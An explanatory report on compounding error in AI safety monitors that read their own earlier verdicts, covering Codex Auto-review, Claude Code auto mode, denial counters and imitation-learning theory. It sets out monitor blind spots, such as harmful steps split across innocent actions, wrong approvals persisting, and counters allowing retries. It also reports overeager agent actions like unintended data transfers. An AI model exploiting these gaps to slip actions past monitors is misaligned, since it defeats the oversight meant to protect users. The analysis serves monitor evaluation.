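# Compounding error in safety monitors that condition on their own previous judgments

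## What does it mean for a safety monitor to use its own earlier verdicts?

A safety monitor is a model or classifier that judges whether what an AI agent says or does is safe. The agent is usually a language model running in a loop. It reads the conversation so far, writes a message or calls a tool (to open a file, run a command or send an email), receives the result and starts again. Some monitors read their own earlier judgments before making the next one, so a mistake can become part of the evidence for a later judgment. Robots trained by imitation and models that generate text are known to go wrong in this way when they must act on their own past output, but it is much less clear whether monitors do too.

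A verdict is a single judgment by a monitor, which may be a label (safe or unsafe), a score, or an approval or denial. The monitor reaches it by reading the transcript, the record of user messages, agent messages, actions and results. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a monitor by the part of the transcript it sees, when it judges, and the function that turns what it sees into a suspicion score. The paper lists whether the monitor keeps state as a further design choice. Carried state is whatever a monitor keeps from one judgment to the next, which may be a verdict, a score, a summary, a list of evidence, or a hidden vector (a string of numbers inside the model). A stateless monitor keeps nothing from its earlier judgments and works from the transcript alone.

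A monitor's miss rate is the share of harmful items it passes as safe, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Lowering one usually raises the other. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports both rates for a checker that approves or blocks a coding agent's actions. Its fast first stage missed 6.6% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions and blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary ones. A slower second stage, which rechecked only the actions the first had flagged, cut the false alarm rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%.

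A passive monitor's verdicts may go into a log for a person to read later, but they do not change what the agent does next. A gating monitor allows or blocks actions, so its verdicts change the rest of the transcript. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate at OpenAI that returns each denial to the agent with a reason. In more than half of cases, the agent then finds another acceptable way to do the job. A gate can also act before the agent chooses its next action. *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that removes risky tools from the agent's list at that stage.

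### An agent that takes five actions

Suppose a user asks an agent to write up the quarter's deliveries and send the report to an outside supplier. The agent does the following:

1. It lists the files on the company's shared drive.
2. It copies a table of staff salaries into its working folder.
3. It writes the delivery report in the same folder.
4. It compresses the folder into an archive.
5. It emails the archive to the supplier.

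The monitor passes the second action, which it should have flagged because nobody asked for salary data. The fifth action looks like exactly what the user requested, and it is harmful only because the archive now contains the salaries. Whether the monitor can detect that harm depends on what it reads when it judges the fifth action.

| Monitor | What it reads at step five |
|---|---|
| Stateless, current action only | "Email the archive to the supplier" |
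| Stateless, whole transcript | The user's request, all five actions and their results |
| Carried verdicts, whole transcript | The same, plus "action 2: safe" and the verdicts on actions 1, 3 and 4 |
| Carried summary, current action only | "Email the archive to the supplier", plus "routine file work so far, no concerns" |

A monitor that reads only the current action has no reason to flag it. A stateless monitor that reads the whole transcript can reassess the salary table with better evidence, since the email now shows where the table is going. A monitor that also reads its earlier verdicts has the same evidence, but with a label marking it as harmless. We would need to measure how much that label affects the monitor's judgment. If the monitor carries forward only a summary, it no longer has the evidence, so the mistake at step two makes a miss at step five almost certain.

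The example above is invented, but the pattern appears in published research. Pramod and colleagues study decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. Their harmful cases have between three and thirteen such requests, with a median of seven. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) describes almost the same sequence as the example, in which an agent reads a sensitive file and later sends its contents outside.

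Their experiment also shows why designers want a monitor to carry state between turns. They wrote 120 sessions, 95 of which included a harmful turn that a monitor could recognize only by considering the earlier turns. Their monitor caught none of the 95 when it judged each turn alone. With a session memory, it caught all of them and raised no false alarms on the 25 harmless sessions. The perfect score is only weak evidence about real use, because sessions that the developers wrote themselves are an easy test. The memory held the sensitive items already exposed, the permissions used, the running cost, and a count of repeated unsafe attempts. Only the count consists of verdicts. The other items record what the agent did, so a monitor can carry them forward without relying on its own earlier judgments.

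Many systems do carry their earlier verdicts forward. According to *SpecGuard* (2026), most guard models classify single prompts, responses or turns and then aggregate these local decisions into a judgment on the conversation. If the local decision on the salary table was "safe", the aggregation step receives that verdict but not the table.

### How a verdict comes back as input

The simplest way for a monitor to use its earlier verdicts is to have them in its prompt, the input that a language model reads before it answers. For example, a designer might include "action 2: safe" in the prompt for judging action 5. Often nobody intends the earlier verdict to influence the later one. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) points out that a score can stay in the input of a later call as a tag on a revised draft, a label from an earlier stage,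 or the result of a previous round of self-evaluation, while the designers assume that each judgment is independent. The paper studies language models that grade text rather than safety monitors, but a safety monitor's earlier verdicts can enter its prompt in the same ways.

A verdict can also return inside a running score or summary. The guard in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) keeps an evolving picture of the session's risk, including what the conversation has disclosed so far and how far refusals have softened. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Does Not Compose*, give an explicit formula for agents that work through many rounds unattended. The score after round $i$ is

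$$\Xi_i = \max(r_i,\ \gamma\,\Xi_{i-1}),$$

where $r_i$ is the new risk and $\gamma$ is a discount below one, so that old suspicion fades. (Once a fixed rule detects certain violations, $\gamma$ becomes one and the score stops fading.) Apply this to the five actions with a discount of 0.9. Had the monitor scored the salary table at a correct 0.8, about 0.58 of suspicion would remain at step five. It scored the table at 0.1, and 0.07 remains.

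How far such an error spreads depends on the rule for combining scores. If the monitor takes the maximum, a past miss doesn't lower a high new score, but a past false alarm keeps the combined score high. If it takes the average, a past miss can also hide a new detection. For example, an old score of 0.1 and a new score of 0.8 average to 0.45, which is below a threshold of 0.5. A count of denials is also a running score. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a gate that interrupts the agent after three denials in a row and resets the count after any review that does not end in denial, so one wrong approval gives the agent more attempts.

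A monitor can also receive its earlier verdicts implicitly. If the monitor gates every action and the transcript at step five shows the salary table in the working folder, then the copying ran and the monitor must have approved it. Even a stateless monitor receives this verdict through the transcript, although nobody wrote it down. The inference fails for a passive monitor, because every action runs regardless of its verdict. Denials are easier to see. In the scheme of Pramod and colleagues, for example, the monitor adds a block message to the transcript.

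There is weak evidence that earlier approvals may mislead a monitor. Anthropic found that in most of its checker's misses, the checker had detected the danger but then accepted "approval-shaped evidence" that did not cover the action, such as an earlier approval of a similar action. Anthropic treats such approvals as signs of the user's consent, so the finding applies to a monitor's own approvals only by analogy.

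Retraining is the slowest route. Human labels are expensive, so a developer may train the next version of a monitor on labels from the current one. The salary table then enters the training data as an example of safe behaviour, and the new monitor learns to pass similar copying in unrelated sessions. Flags can also shape a test set, though the effect is milder. Anthropic took its 52 dangerous actions from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or a flag came afterwards, so the set could not include misses that nobody noticed.

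Text in the prompt, running scores and implied approvals affect a monitor's judgments within one session, over minutes or hours, while retraining affects them over months and for every user. Running scores can also be designed to carry over between sessions. Wu and colleagues observe that widely used safeguards reset their state whenever the agent starts a new run. They argue for keeping that state across runs, because an attacker can spread the steps of an attack over several of them.

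### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test gives the monitor correct or fixed earlier verdicts, while a closed-loop test gives it its own. Self-driving car researchers make the same distinction. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that open-loop evaluation scores a driving system on the situations an expert driver met, while closed-loop evaluation scores it on the situations it brings about itself.

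A monitor can pass an open-loop test, where the history contains correct verdicts, and still fail when the history contains its own. In the five-action example, the monitor flags the email when a tester puts the correct verdict, "action 2: unsafe", in the history. In use, the history contains the monitor's own verdict of "safe" instead, and it lets the email through. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the monitor gets the second action wrong in 10% of sessions, and that it misses the email 5% of the time when that earlier verdict is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong. The open-loop test would give a miss rate of 5% because it never includes a wrong verdict, but the true rate would be 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40%, or 8.5%.

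The closed-loop test is easy to run on a passive monitor, because a tester can replay recorded transcripts and let the monitor's own verdicts accumulate. Testing a gating monitor requires a live agent, because if the monitor blocks the copying at step two, the recorded steps three to five no longer show what would happen. A gate that ends the run at its first flag can still be tested on recordings, since they remain valid up to that point. *OSGuard* (2026) tests one guard on single prepared actions and during live tasks, where the agent receives feedback after a block and proposes a new action.

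Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves that no amount of data recorded without a gate can show how an agent will respond to being blocked. He constructs two systems whose monitors make the same trade-off between misses and false alarms and whose agents behave identically when no gate is present. After a block, one agent stops safely and the other proposes a new violation.

Ray also ran 389 tasks with and without a gate. One gate stopped 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 new ones appeared. A lighter gate stopped 29 and 22 new ones appeared, so it barely reduced the total. Ray takes the new attacks as proof that blocking changes what follows, which is right if the agent would have behaved the same way on an ungated repeat. But the new attacks aren't evidence about carried verdicts, because a gate can alter its own future input through the agent's reaction without ever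 reading its earlier decisions. A further test is needed to show whether a closed-loop failure comes from the agent's reaction or from the gate's use of its earlier verdicts.

Outside monitoring, open-loop scores are informative but can rank two designs in the wrong order. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.90 between open-loop and closed-loop driving scores, and gives small deviations that grow over long routes as a likely cause of the remaining gap. For robot arms, *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026) reports that the system that looked most robust in open loop was the most fragile in closed loop.

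*Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) compromises by keeping a model's own earlier decisions and reasoning in its history when they match the reference answer, and using the reference when they don't. This would be the wrong compromise for a monitor because it removes the mistakes whose effect is in question.

### When errors count as drift

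Errors accumulate over a long session even if the monitor's reliability stays constant. Wu and colleagues calculate that a safeguard that is 95% effective in each round, with independent failures, has about a 51% chance of failing at least once in fourteen rounds (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51). This is a serious problem for anyone running agents overnight, but it is not drift, because the fourteenth verdict is as reliable as the first.

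Drift means that past verdicts raise the chance of future errors. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) gives a simple model in which every error adds a fixed amount to the error rate until the robot is wrong at every step. If the rate starts at 5% and rises by five percentage points with each error, it reaches 100% after nineteen errors.

A rising error rate does not by itself show drift. In a study for Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each met one dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. The testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests, while the automatic checker's block rate stayed flat. The testers' decline may be due to fatigue rather than earlier mistakes. The checker's flat rate is evidence from a real monitor against a general decline with session length. But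 the study did not separate sessions by whether the checker had already made an error, so it does not show what happens after one.

The fresh error rate, $a$, is the chance of a wrong verdict when the previous verdict was right, and error persistence, $b$, is the chance of a wrong verdict when the previous verdict was wrong. Drift requires $b$ to be larger than $a$ because earlier errors cause later ones. $b$ can also be larger for other reasons. For example, if a transcript is in a language the monitor reads badly, it will get many verdicts wrong in a row without any of them causing the next. Researchers can test for drift by holding the transcript fixed, changing only the earlier verdict from right to wrong, and checking whether errors become more common. For a gating monitor, what the agent does after each verdict also matters, and only live runs can show that.

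Even a monitor that drifts may be better than a stateless one. Suppose a stateless monitor misses the email to the supplier 20% of the time, compared with the 5% and 40% above. Carrying the earlier verdict forward then lowers the overall miss rate if that verdict is wrong in fewer than about 43% of sessions.

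## Which monitors in use today see their own earlier verdicts?

The coding agents Codex, from OpenAI, and Claude Code, from Anthropic, each come with a gating monitor that can approve or block risky actions in place of the user. OpenAI's monitor reads its own earlier verdicts, while Anthropic's does not read them directly but may be able to infer some of them. Both companies also count denials in ordinary code, outside the monitor's prompt.

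### How Codex's reviewer came to read its own verdicts

Codex runs in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and blocks network access. It has to ask before acting outside it. Since April 2026, users have been able to hand these requests to Auto-review, a separate model that the code calls the "guardian". OpenAI publishes the code with a dated description of each change, so outsiders can follow how the reviewer's memory developed.

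Navigara's *Charley Cunningham* (2026) collects descriptions by the OpenAI engineer of that name. The first version, dated 7 March 2026, gave the reviewer a shortened recent transcript and the proposed action, and approved the action only if the reviewer's risk score was below 80. On 16 March, Cunningham changed the code to reuse one reviewer session for many approvals, which saved time by not starting a new session for each. The code cleared the session's history before each review so that "prior guardian decisions do not leak into later approvals", and he added a test to catch such leaks.

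OpenAI had reversed this by 20 March. A change of that date, *Add guardian follow-up reminder*, includes a sample of what the reviewer receives at its second review. The sample contains the earlier request, the reviewer's answer (with a risk level, a score, a written rationale and a list of evidence), a reminder, and then the new request with the transcript repeated from the start. An automated test now checks that the first rationale appears in the second request.

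The reminder begins "Use prior reviews as context, not binding precedent." It also tells the reviewer to follow the workspace's policy, and to treat a rejected action as authorized if the user has approved it after hearing the concrete risks. The engineers evidently worried that the reviewer would follow its old verdicts too closely, but they published no test of whether the reminder prevents this.

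Neither description explains the reversal. One plausible reason is speed, because a model provider can reuse its computation on text that a new request shares with the previous one. The instruction about rejected actions suggests another reason, which is that a reviewer that remembers a denial can recognize that the user has since overruled it.

Two changes in April affected the evidence that accompanies the verdicts. Before 7 April, according to OpenAI's *Codex CLI (Rust Implementation)*, the code replaced the entire transcript with a placeholder if the user's messages alone exceeded the length limit. A reviewer asked to allow a network connection might then see the address but not the command that needed it. Its most recent information about the agent could have been what remained in its session from earlier reviews. The new code instead keeps a selection of messages and recent tool calls.

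On 10 April, OpenAI stopped resending the full transcript for each review. According to Vaughan (2026), in *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts*, the reviewer now receives only the items added since its last review, unless Codex has shortened the agent's conversation or someone has rolled it back, in which case it gets the full transcript again. Suppose the reviewer approves a download early in a session and later has to judge an upload. In March it would have seen the download again in a fresh copy of the transcript, but after the change the download appears only in the older part of its session, followed by its own approval. The reviewer therefore has less occasion to re-examine it. OpenAI also can't go back to clearing the session history without resending the transcript, because that history now contains the older evidence as well as the older verdicts.

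The most recent change, dated 2 September 2026, is in a pre-release version of Codex. Vaughan, in *Codex CLI v0.153.0-alpha.5 & alpha.6*, reports that the reviewer's history now survives restarts and compaction, in which Codex replaces a long conversation with a shorter one. After compaction, some review models receive a compact record of what was approved, and others receive the retained approval records. If the user rolls back one input, the code removes only the matching entry. A wrong approval may therefore outlast some of the evidence that would show it was wrong.

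A user could easily miss all this, because OpenAI's documentation does not mention earlier reviews when it lists what the reviewer typically sees. In a copy from May 2026, the list includes user messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and results, and the action awaiting approval. The documentation does describe a way to correct a wrong denial. The user picks the denied action from a list and allows one retry, and the reviewer sees a marker of this decision when it judges the retry. The reviewer can still refuse if the policy does not let users override that kind of denial. Wrong approvals have no matching marker, so a false alarm in the reviewer's history is more likely to be corrected than a miss is. The reviewer can also run read-only checks, which might expose an old mistake, but OpenAI says it rarely does.

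### Auto-review's published results

Trębacz and colleagues reported on 30 April 2026 that Auto-review approved 99.1% of actions that needed permission to leave the sandbox, in a sample of OpenAI's internal sessions where users had approved the requests. It denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overeager behaviour, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations, and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. The prompt injection figure covers attacks that run code remotely, steal secrets or upload data. It falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, but Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional misses too minor to block.

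These tests do not compare the reviewer's performance with and without its earlier verdicts, or when it sees its own verdicts and when it sees correct ones, so we cannot calculate how much more often it errs after an error. On another test, the hard version of MonitoringBench, the reviewer scored 96.1%, but a denial anywhere in the session counts as a success. A reviewer that approves two harmful actions and denies the third passes, so it could drift a good deal without lowering its score.

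It is also unclear which design produced the 99.1%. The sample comes from March 2026, when OpenAI switched from clearing the reviewer's history to keeping it, and Trębacz and colleagues do not say whether the reviewer could see earlier reviews during the measurement. The model may also have changed. Vaughan's *Purpose-Built Agent Models* reports that on 16 April OpenAI replaced GPT-5.4 in the reviewer's code with a model named codex-auto-review. Two weeks later, Trębacz and colleagues still named GPT-5.4 Thinking as the reviewer, so the new name may refer to the same model.

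Auto-review judges only a small share of what the agent does. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. At that rate, a session of 200 actions would leave about fourteen verdicts in the reviewer's history, nearly all of them approvals. The reviewer might not have judged the copying of the salary table in the earlier example, because Codex can read files and write to its working folder without leaving the sandbox. It would then judge the email with no "safe" label on the copying. But a long run of approvals might itself make another approval more likely. The 90.3% figure could reflect such an effect only if the synthetic cases came with similar histories, and Trębacz and colleagues do not specify whether they did.

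OpenAI may have the data to investigate whether reusing a reviewer's session affects its verdicts. *Commit Graph*, a copy of the code's change log, includes an April 2026 change that records each review's outcome and whether the session was reused. Comparing outcomes between reused and new sessions would be misleading, because reused sessions come later in a task, when the agent may be attempting different things. A fairer test would be to clear the history in a random sample of sessions and resend the transcript.

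### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The code strips out the agent's prose, which could sway the classifier toward a bad decision, and the tool results, which may contain instructions planted by an attacker. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse on a test set of overeager actions. With tool calls alone, it had its lowest miss rate but blocked actions that the user had plainly requested. Extra context can therefore harm a real monitor, but none of these tests measured the effect of including the monitor's own verdicts.

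When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the denial as a tool result. The code strips tool results from the classifier's input, so the classifier does not see its own denials or the reasons for them. Anthropic does not say whether the blocked tool call stays in that input or, if it does, whether the code marks it as denied. Without a mark, a blocked deletion would look the same as one that ran, and the classifier might treat it as a precedent for the next deletion.

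The classifier's first stage does not pass its verdict to the second either. Both stages get the same prompt, except for the final instruction. The second stage could infer from running at all that the first raised a flag, but nothing in Anthropic's description suggests that the prompt mentions the flag.

An earlier verdict can matter more when the agent delegates work to a second agent, or subagent. Inside the subagent, the main agent's instruction replaces the user's message, so the task looks fully authorized. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the task at the handoff. If the classifier wrongly passes the task, its later judgments start from an instruction that the user never gave. A second check reviews all the subagent's actions when the subagent returns its results, but by then the actions have already run, and the check can only attach a warning.

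Anthropic first reported a 17% miss rate for the complete classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. That is nine of 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier misread what the user had consented to. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), which does not authorize overwriting the project's history.

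Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the prompt but found no wording that helped more than it hurt. This is some reason to doubt that a short reminder like OpenAI's is enough, but the evidence is weak because Anthropic's difficulty was with signs of the user's consent, and a model might treat its own past verdicts differently.

Anthropic published newer figures on 7 August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default on most of its paid plans. In the study with 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers themselves blocked 13.6%. Separately, the safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic cases inserted into real coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public, and the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell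 from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the rate on real traffic, and it did not publish an update to the 17% figure.

Anthropic has also made data exfiltration a "hard deny", which the classifier should never approve even at the user's request. This removes part of the problem with misread consent, since an earlier approval can't authorize exfiltration.

| Monitor | Test set | Errors |
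|---|---|---|
| Auto-review, reported April 2026 | Escalated actions that users had approved | 0.9% denied |
| Auto-review, reported April 2026 | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% missed |
| Auto mode on Sonnet 4.6 | 10,000 real actions | 0.4% false alarms |
| Auto mode on Sonnet 4.6 | 52 real overeager actions | 17% missed |
| Auto mode on Sonnet 4.6 | 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data | 5.7% missed |
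| Auto mode, reported August 2026 | Dangerous commands in 1,053 test sessions | 11% missed |
| Auto mode, reported August 2026 | Apollo's attacks, after changes | 7% missed |

These rates do not show which design is better, because each company used its own test cases. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, the company Trajectory Labs ran both products on the same 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. This result does not show that the monitors' memory made the difference, because the agents already differed widely without any monitor. Attacks then succeeded 0.09% of the time against the Claude models and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

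### Denial counters

Both products stop an agent after repeated denials. Claude Code stops it after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. Codex stops it after three in a row, or after ten among the last fifty reviews within one turn, meaning the work that follows a user's message. The code keeps these counts without showing them to the monitor, so a wrong denial can bring the agent closer to the limit without making the monitor more likely to deny the next action.

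Ordinary false alarms should rarely trigger the limits of three denials in a row or twenty in total. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, Claude Code's classifier would judge about 5,000 harmless actions, on average, before reaching twenty denials. Three false alarms in a row would be extremely unlikely if the errors were independent, but the errors may be correlated, since an agent often retries a denied action with slight changes and the classifier may deny each version.

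The counters also give a harmful agent several attempts. If the agent proposes one harmful action after another and the classifier misses each independently with a probability of 17%, it blocks the first three with a probability of 0.83³, or about 57%. In the other 43% of sessions, at least one harmful action runs before the counter reaches three. With Auto-review's 9.7% miss rate on synthetic cases, the same calculation gives 26%. Auto-review's memory may help, because a reviewer that reads its correct denial of the first attempt may recognize the second as a retry. But if it wrongly approved the first, that memory could make it more likely to approve the second.

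When a counter trips, Codex ends the turn. Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or shuts down if running without an interface. The user may be a poor substitute for the monitor, because the testers blocked so few dangerous commands, but someone who has just learned of three denials would probably look more carefully than the testers did. Both counters track only denials, so a monitor that had drifted towards approving everything would never trip them.

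## Why do errors compound in policies learned by imitation?

A policy is a rule that chooses a system's next action from what it observes. In behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, developers record an expert and train a policy to copy the expert's action in each state the expert visited. A state is the situation at one step, such as a car's speed and the view from its camera. Each recorded step is a separate training example.

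Once the policy is in control, however, its actions affect which states it encounters. A small steering error can take the car to a part of the road where the expert never drove, and the policy has no examples of what to do there. This difference between the inputs in training and the inputs in use is called covariate shift. Researchers have studied it in simulated cars, walking robots and video games rather than in safety monitors.

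### How a 1% error rate can cost 37 steps

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of errors can grow with the square of the length of the task. Let the policy run for $T$ steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step. Let $\epsilon$ be the average chance that it picks a different action from the expert, measured on the states the expert visits. If $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total cost and $J(\pi^*)$ is the expert's, then

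$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

The proof is short if the expert always takes the same action in the same state. Until its first mistake, the policy passes through the same states as the expert, so its error rate is the one measured on the expert's states. Let $\epsilon_i$ be that error rate at step $i$. The chance of at least one mistake by step $t$ is at most $\epsilon_1 + \dots + \epsilon_t$, which cannot exceed $T\epsilon$ because the $\epsilon_i$ average to $\epsilon$ over the $T$ steps. In the worst case, the policy incurs the full cost of 1 at every step after a mistake, so the expected extra cost is at most $T\epsilon$ at any one step and $T^2\epsilon$ over all $T$ steps.

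Suppose a policy runs for 100 steps with an error rate of 1%, and never recovers from a mistake. It is wrong at step $t$ unless it has avoided every error so far, so the expected number of wrong steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1 - 0.99^t\right) = 100 - 99\left(1 - 0.99^{100}\right) \approx 37.$$

If errors did not persist, the expected number of wrong steps would be 100 × 0.01, or 1. About 37% of runs contain no mistake, and the other 63% contain 59 wrong steps on average, so a developer who watches a few runs may see nothing wrong. With the same policy, the expected number of wrong steps in a ten-step task is about 0.53, so making the task ten times longer increases that number about seventyfold. The growth slows in longer tasks because the number of wrong steps cannot exceed $T$.

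The bound for this example is 100 rather than 37 because it allows for the worst possible timing, in which all the errors fall on the first step. An average error rate of 1% over 100 steps would then mean a certain mistake on that step, and all 100 steps would be wrong.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) notes that errors can compound at this rate even in simple sequence prediction. It cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a model learns to predict each output from the correct previous one, but then has to predict from its own previous output. After a mistake, the outputs stay wrong until a second mistake happens to flip them back. With the numbers above, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 29 mistakes in 100 outputs, and in a very long sequence about half the outputs are wrong.

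They also prove a much better bound for tasks in which recovery is possible. Suppose the policy has an error rate of $\epsilon$ on the states it visits itself, and that one wrong action adds at most $u$ to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. The extra cost is then at most $uT\epsilon$. If the expert needed at most five steps to undo any mistake, the policy in the example would lose at most five steps on average. An expert driver can recover quickly when a car drifts towards the edge of its lane, but not once it is in a ditch.

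The better bound requires a low error rate on the states the policy reaches, which a test on the expert's recordings does not measure. DAgger, the training method Ross and colleagues propose, has the expert label the states the policy reaches.

### Can a better learning method avoid the quadratic cost?

Ross and Bagnell take the error rate as given and leave open whether a better algorithm could learn from the same demonstrations without the quadratic growth in error. Their example doesn't settle this, because behaviour cloning solves it perfectly after a single demonstration.

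*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) proves that no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth in $T$ in general. Given $N$ demonstrations, every algorithm has some task with $|S|$ states on which its expected loss is at least of order $|S|T^2/N$, up to a maximum of order $T$. Behaviour cloning achieves this rate when the expert is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in a given state at a given step, so no other algorithm can improve on its worst-case loss for such experts by more than a constant factor.

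The hard tasks have one common state, a number of rare states and a bad state. As long as the learner takes the expert's action, its next state is a fresh random draw from the common and rare states. Any other action sends it to the bad state, where it earns nothing until the episode ends. Each rare state comes up with probability $1/(N+1)$ at each step, so the demonstrations may well never show it at that step. The expert's action in a given state can also change from step to step, so seeing a state at step 3 does not help at step 40.

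For instance, with ten rare states and 1,000 demonstrations, the learner has about a 0.4% chance at each step of reaching a state it has no example of. It then has to guess, and if it guesses wrong, it fails for the rest of the episode.

Rajaraman and colleagues prove that the same limit applies when the learner can query the expert during $N$ episodes of its own. The learner can only ask about states it reaches, and it learns nothing useful from the answers once it is in the bad state. It learns the most by following the expert at every step, which gives it the same information as $N$ demonstrations. This limit is for the worst case, so queries may still help in tasks where mistakes are easier to undo.

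*Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) shows that a learner that knows exactly how actions change the state can reduce the factor of $T^2$ to $T^{3/2}$, and that no method can do better in general once there are three or more states. For a task of 100 steps, this reduces the factor from 10,000 to 1,000, ignoring constants. The improvement is possible because the learner can plan a way back to the expert's path.

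### When behaviour cloning does not pay for the horizon

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that the usual analysis makes behaviour cloning look worse than it is. They study training with log loss, which is also the standard loss for language models. If the policy gave probability $p$ to the action the expert took, the loss for that step is $\log(1/p)$. Their main guarantee has these conditions:

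- The set of policies that training can choose from, $\Pi$, contains the expert's policy.
- The expert is deterministic.
- The total reward in an episode lies between 0 and $R$.
- Training finds the policy in $\Pi$ with the lowest log loss on $N$ complete demonstrations.
- $\Pi$ is finite. (Foster and colleagues also extend the result to some infinite sets.)

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learned policy then earns less than the expert by at most

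$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}.$$

The length of the task can affect this formula only indirectly, through $R$ or $\Pi$. If the policy can earn a reward of up to 1 at every step, $R$ equals $T$ and the loss grows linearly, provided the size of $\Pi$ does not grow with $T$. That assumption is reasonable if the policy uses the same parameters at every step. If it has separate parameters for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ grows in proportion to $T$ and the loss grows quadratically again.

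This is consistent with the lower bound of Rajaraman and colleagues, which relies on hard tasks where the expert's action in a given state can change from step to step. If the action in each state stayed the same, 1,000 demonstrations of 100 steps each would show each rare state about 100 times, and the learner would hardly ever have to guess.

It also does not contradict the 37-step calculation, which takes a 1% error rate as given. Foster and colleagues count runs that contain a mistake, rather than mistaken steps. A policy with a 1% error rate per step departs from the expert in 63% of 100-step runs, so it would disagree with the expert somewhere in most of the demonstrations, and training should reject it in favour of a policy that fits them better. If there are enough demonstrations to bring the share of runs with a mistake down to 1%, even a policy that never recovers would lose at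 most one step in 100 on average. Longer demonstrations contain more evidence, so the error rate per step can fall as the task gets longer.

The argument is weaker when the expert acts randomly or $\Pi$ does not contain the expert's policy. If the expert acts randomly and can earn reward at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with $T^2$, unless single actions have little effect on the final result. If $\Pi$ does not contain the expert's policy, some disagreement will remain no matter how much data the developer collects. For training that counts disagreements, Foster and colleagues then give a bound with a term of $RT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the remaining disagreement per step. When $R$ equals $T$, this term is the same as Ross and Bagnell's $T^2\epsilon$. Log loss avoids the extra factor only if some policy in $\Pi$ is close to the expert's by a stricter measure.

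Foster and colleagues tested their theory by training neural networks to imitate expert networks on tasks of different lengths. In Walker2d, where a simulated figure has to walk, the loss relative to the expert stayed about the same as episodes grew from 50 to 500 steps. The loss fell slightly in the Atari game BeamRider, but it rose a little in a simple driving game and clearly in a task where a small language model had to close brackets in the right order. They attribute these increases to longer tasks needing more complex policies, and their rough measure of complexity did rise in both cases.

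The conditions in these experiments favoured the theory, because each copy had the same architecture as its expert and could therefore represent the expert's policy exactly. A developer who trains a policy on human behaviour cannot assume that the policy can represent that behaviour exactly. Foster and colleagues themselves expect instability to occur in practice, and consider the usual theoretical assumptions too coarse to explain it.

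One gap concerns continuous actions such as steering angles. A policy will almost never match the expert's angle exactly, so counting disagreements says little, and it matters more whether small deviations shrink or grow. Suppose a car's distance from the centre of its lane follows

$$x_{t+1} = 0.9\,x_t + u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the steering. The expert starts in the centre and does not steer, so every demonstration contains only $x = 0$ and $u = 0$. A policy that steers by $u = 0.2x$ fits this data perfectly. With the expert's steering, a deviation of one millimetre would shrink by 10% at each step. With the learned policy it grows by 10% at each step, and after 100 steps the car is nearly 14 metres off. The car was stable until the policy started to correct it, and no recording of the expert could have revealed the problem. Foster and colleagues list assumptions about stability as a direction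 for future work.

### Policies that copy their own previous actions

Policies that receive information about their own previous actions are the closest parallel to a monitor that reads its earlier verdicts. They often learn to repeat those actions because experts usually do the same thing for many steps in a row.

Suppose a driver switches between waiting and moving twice in a 100-step recording. A policy that always repeats the previous action will agree with the driver on 98 steps, an error rate of only 2%. When the policy drives, however, the previous action is its own, so if it starts by waiting, it waits forever.

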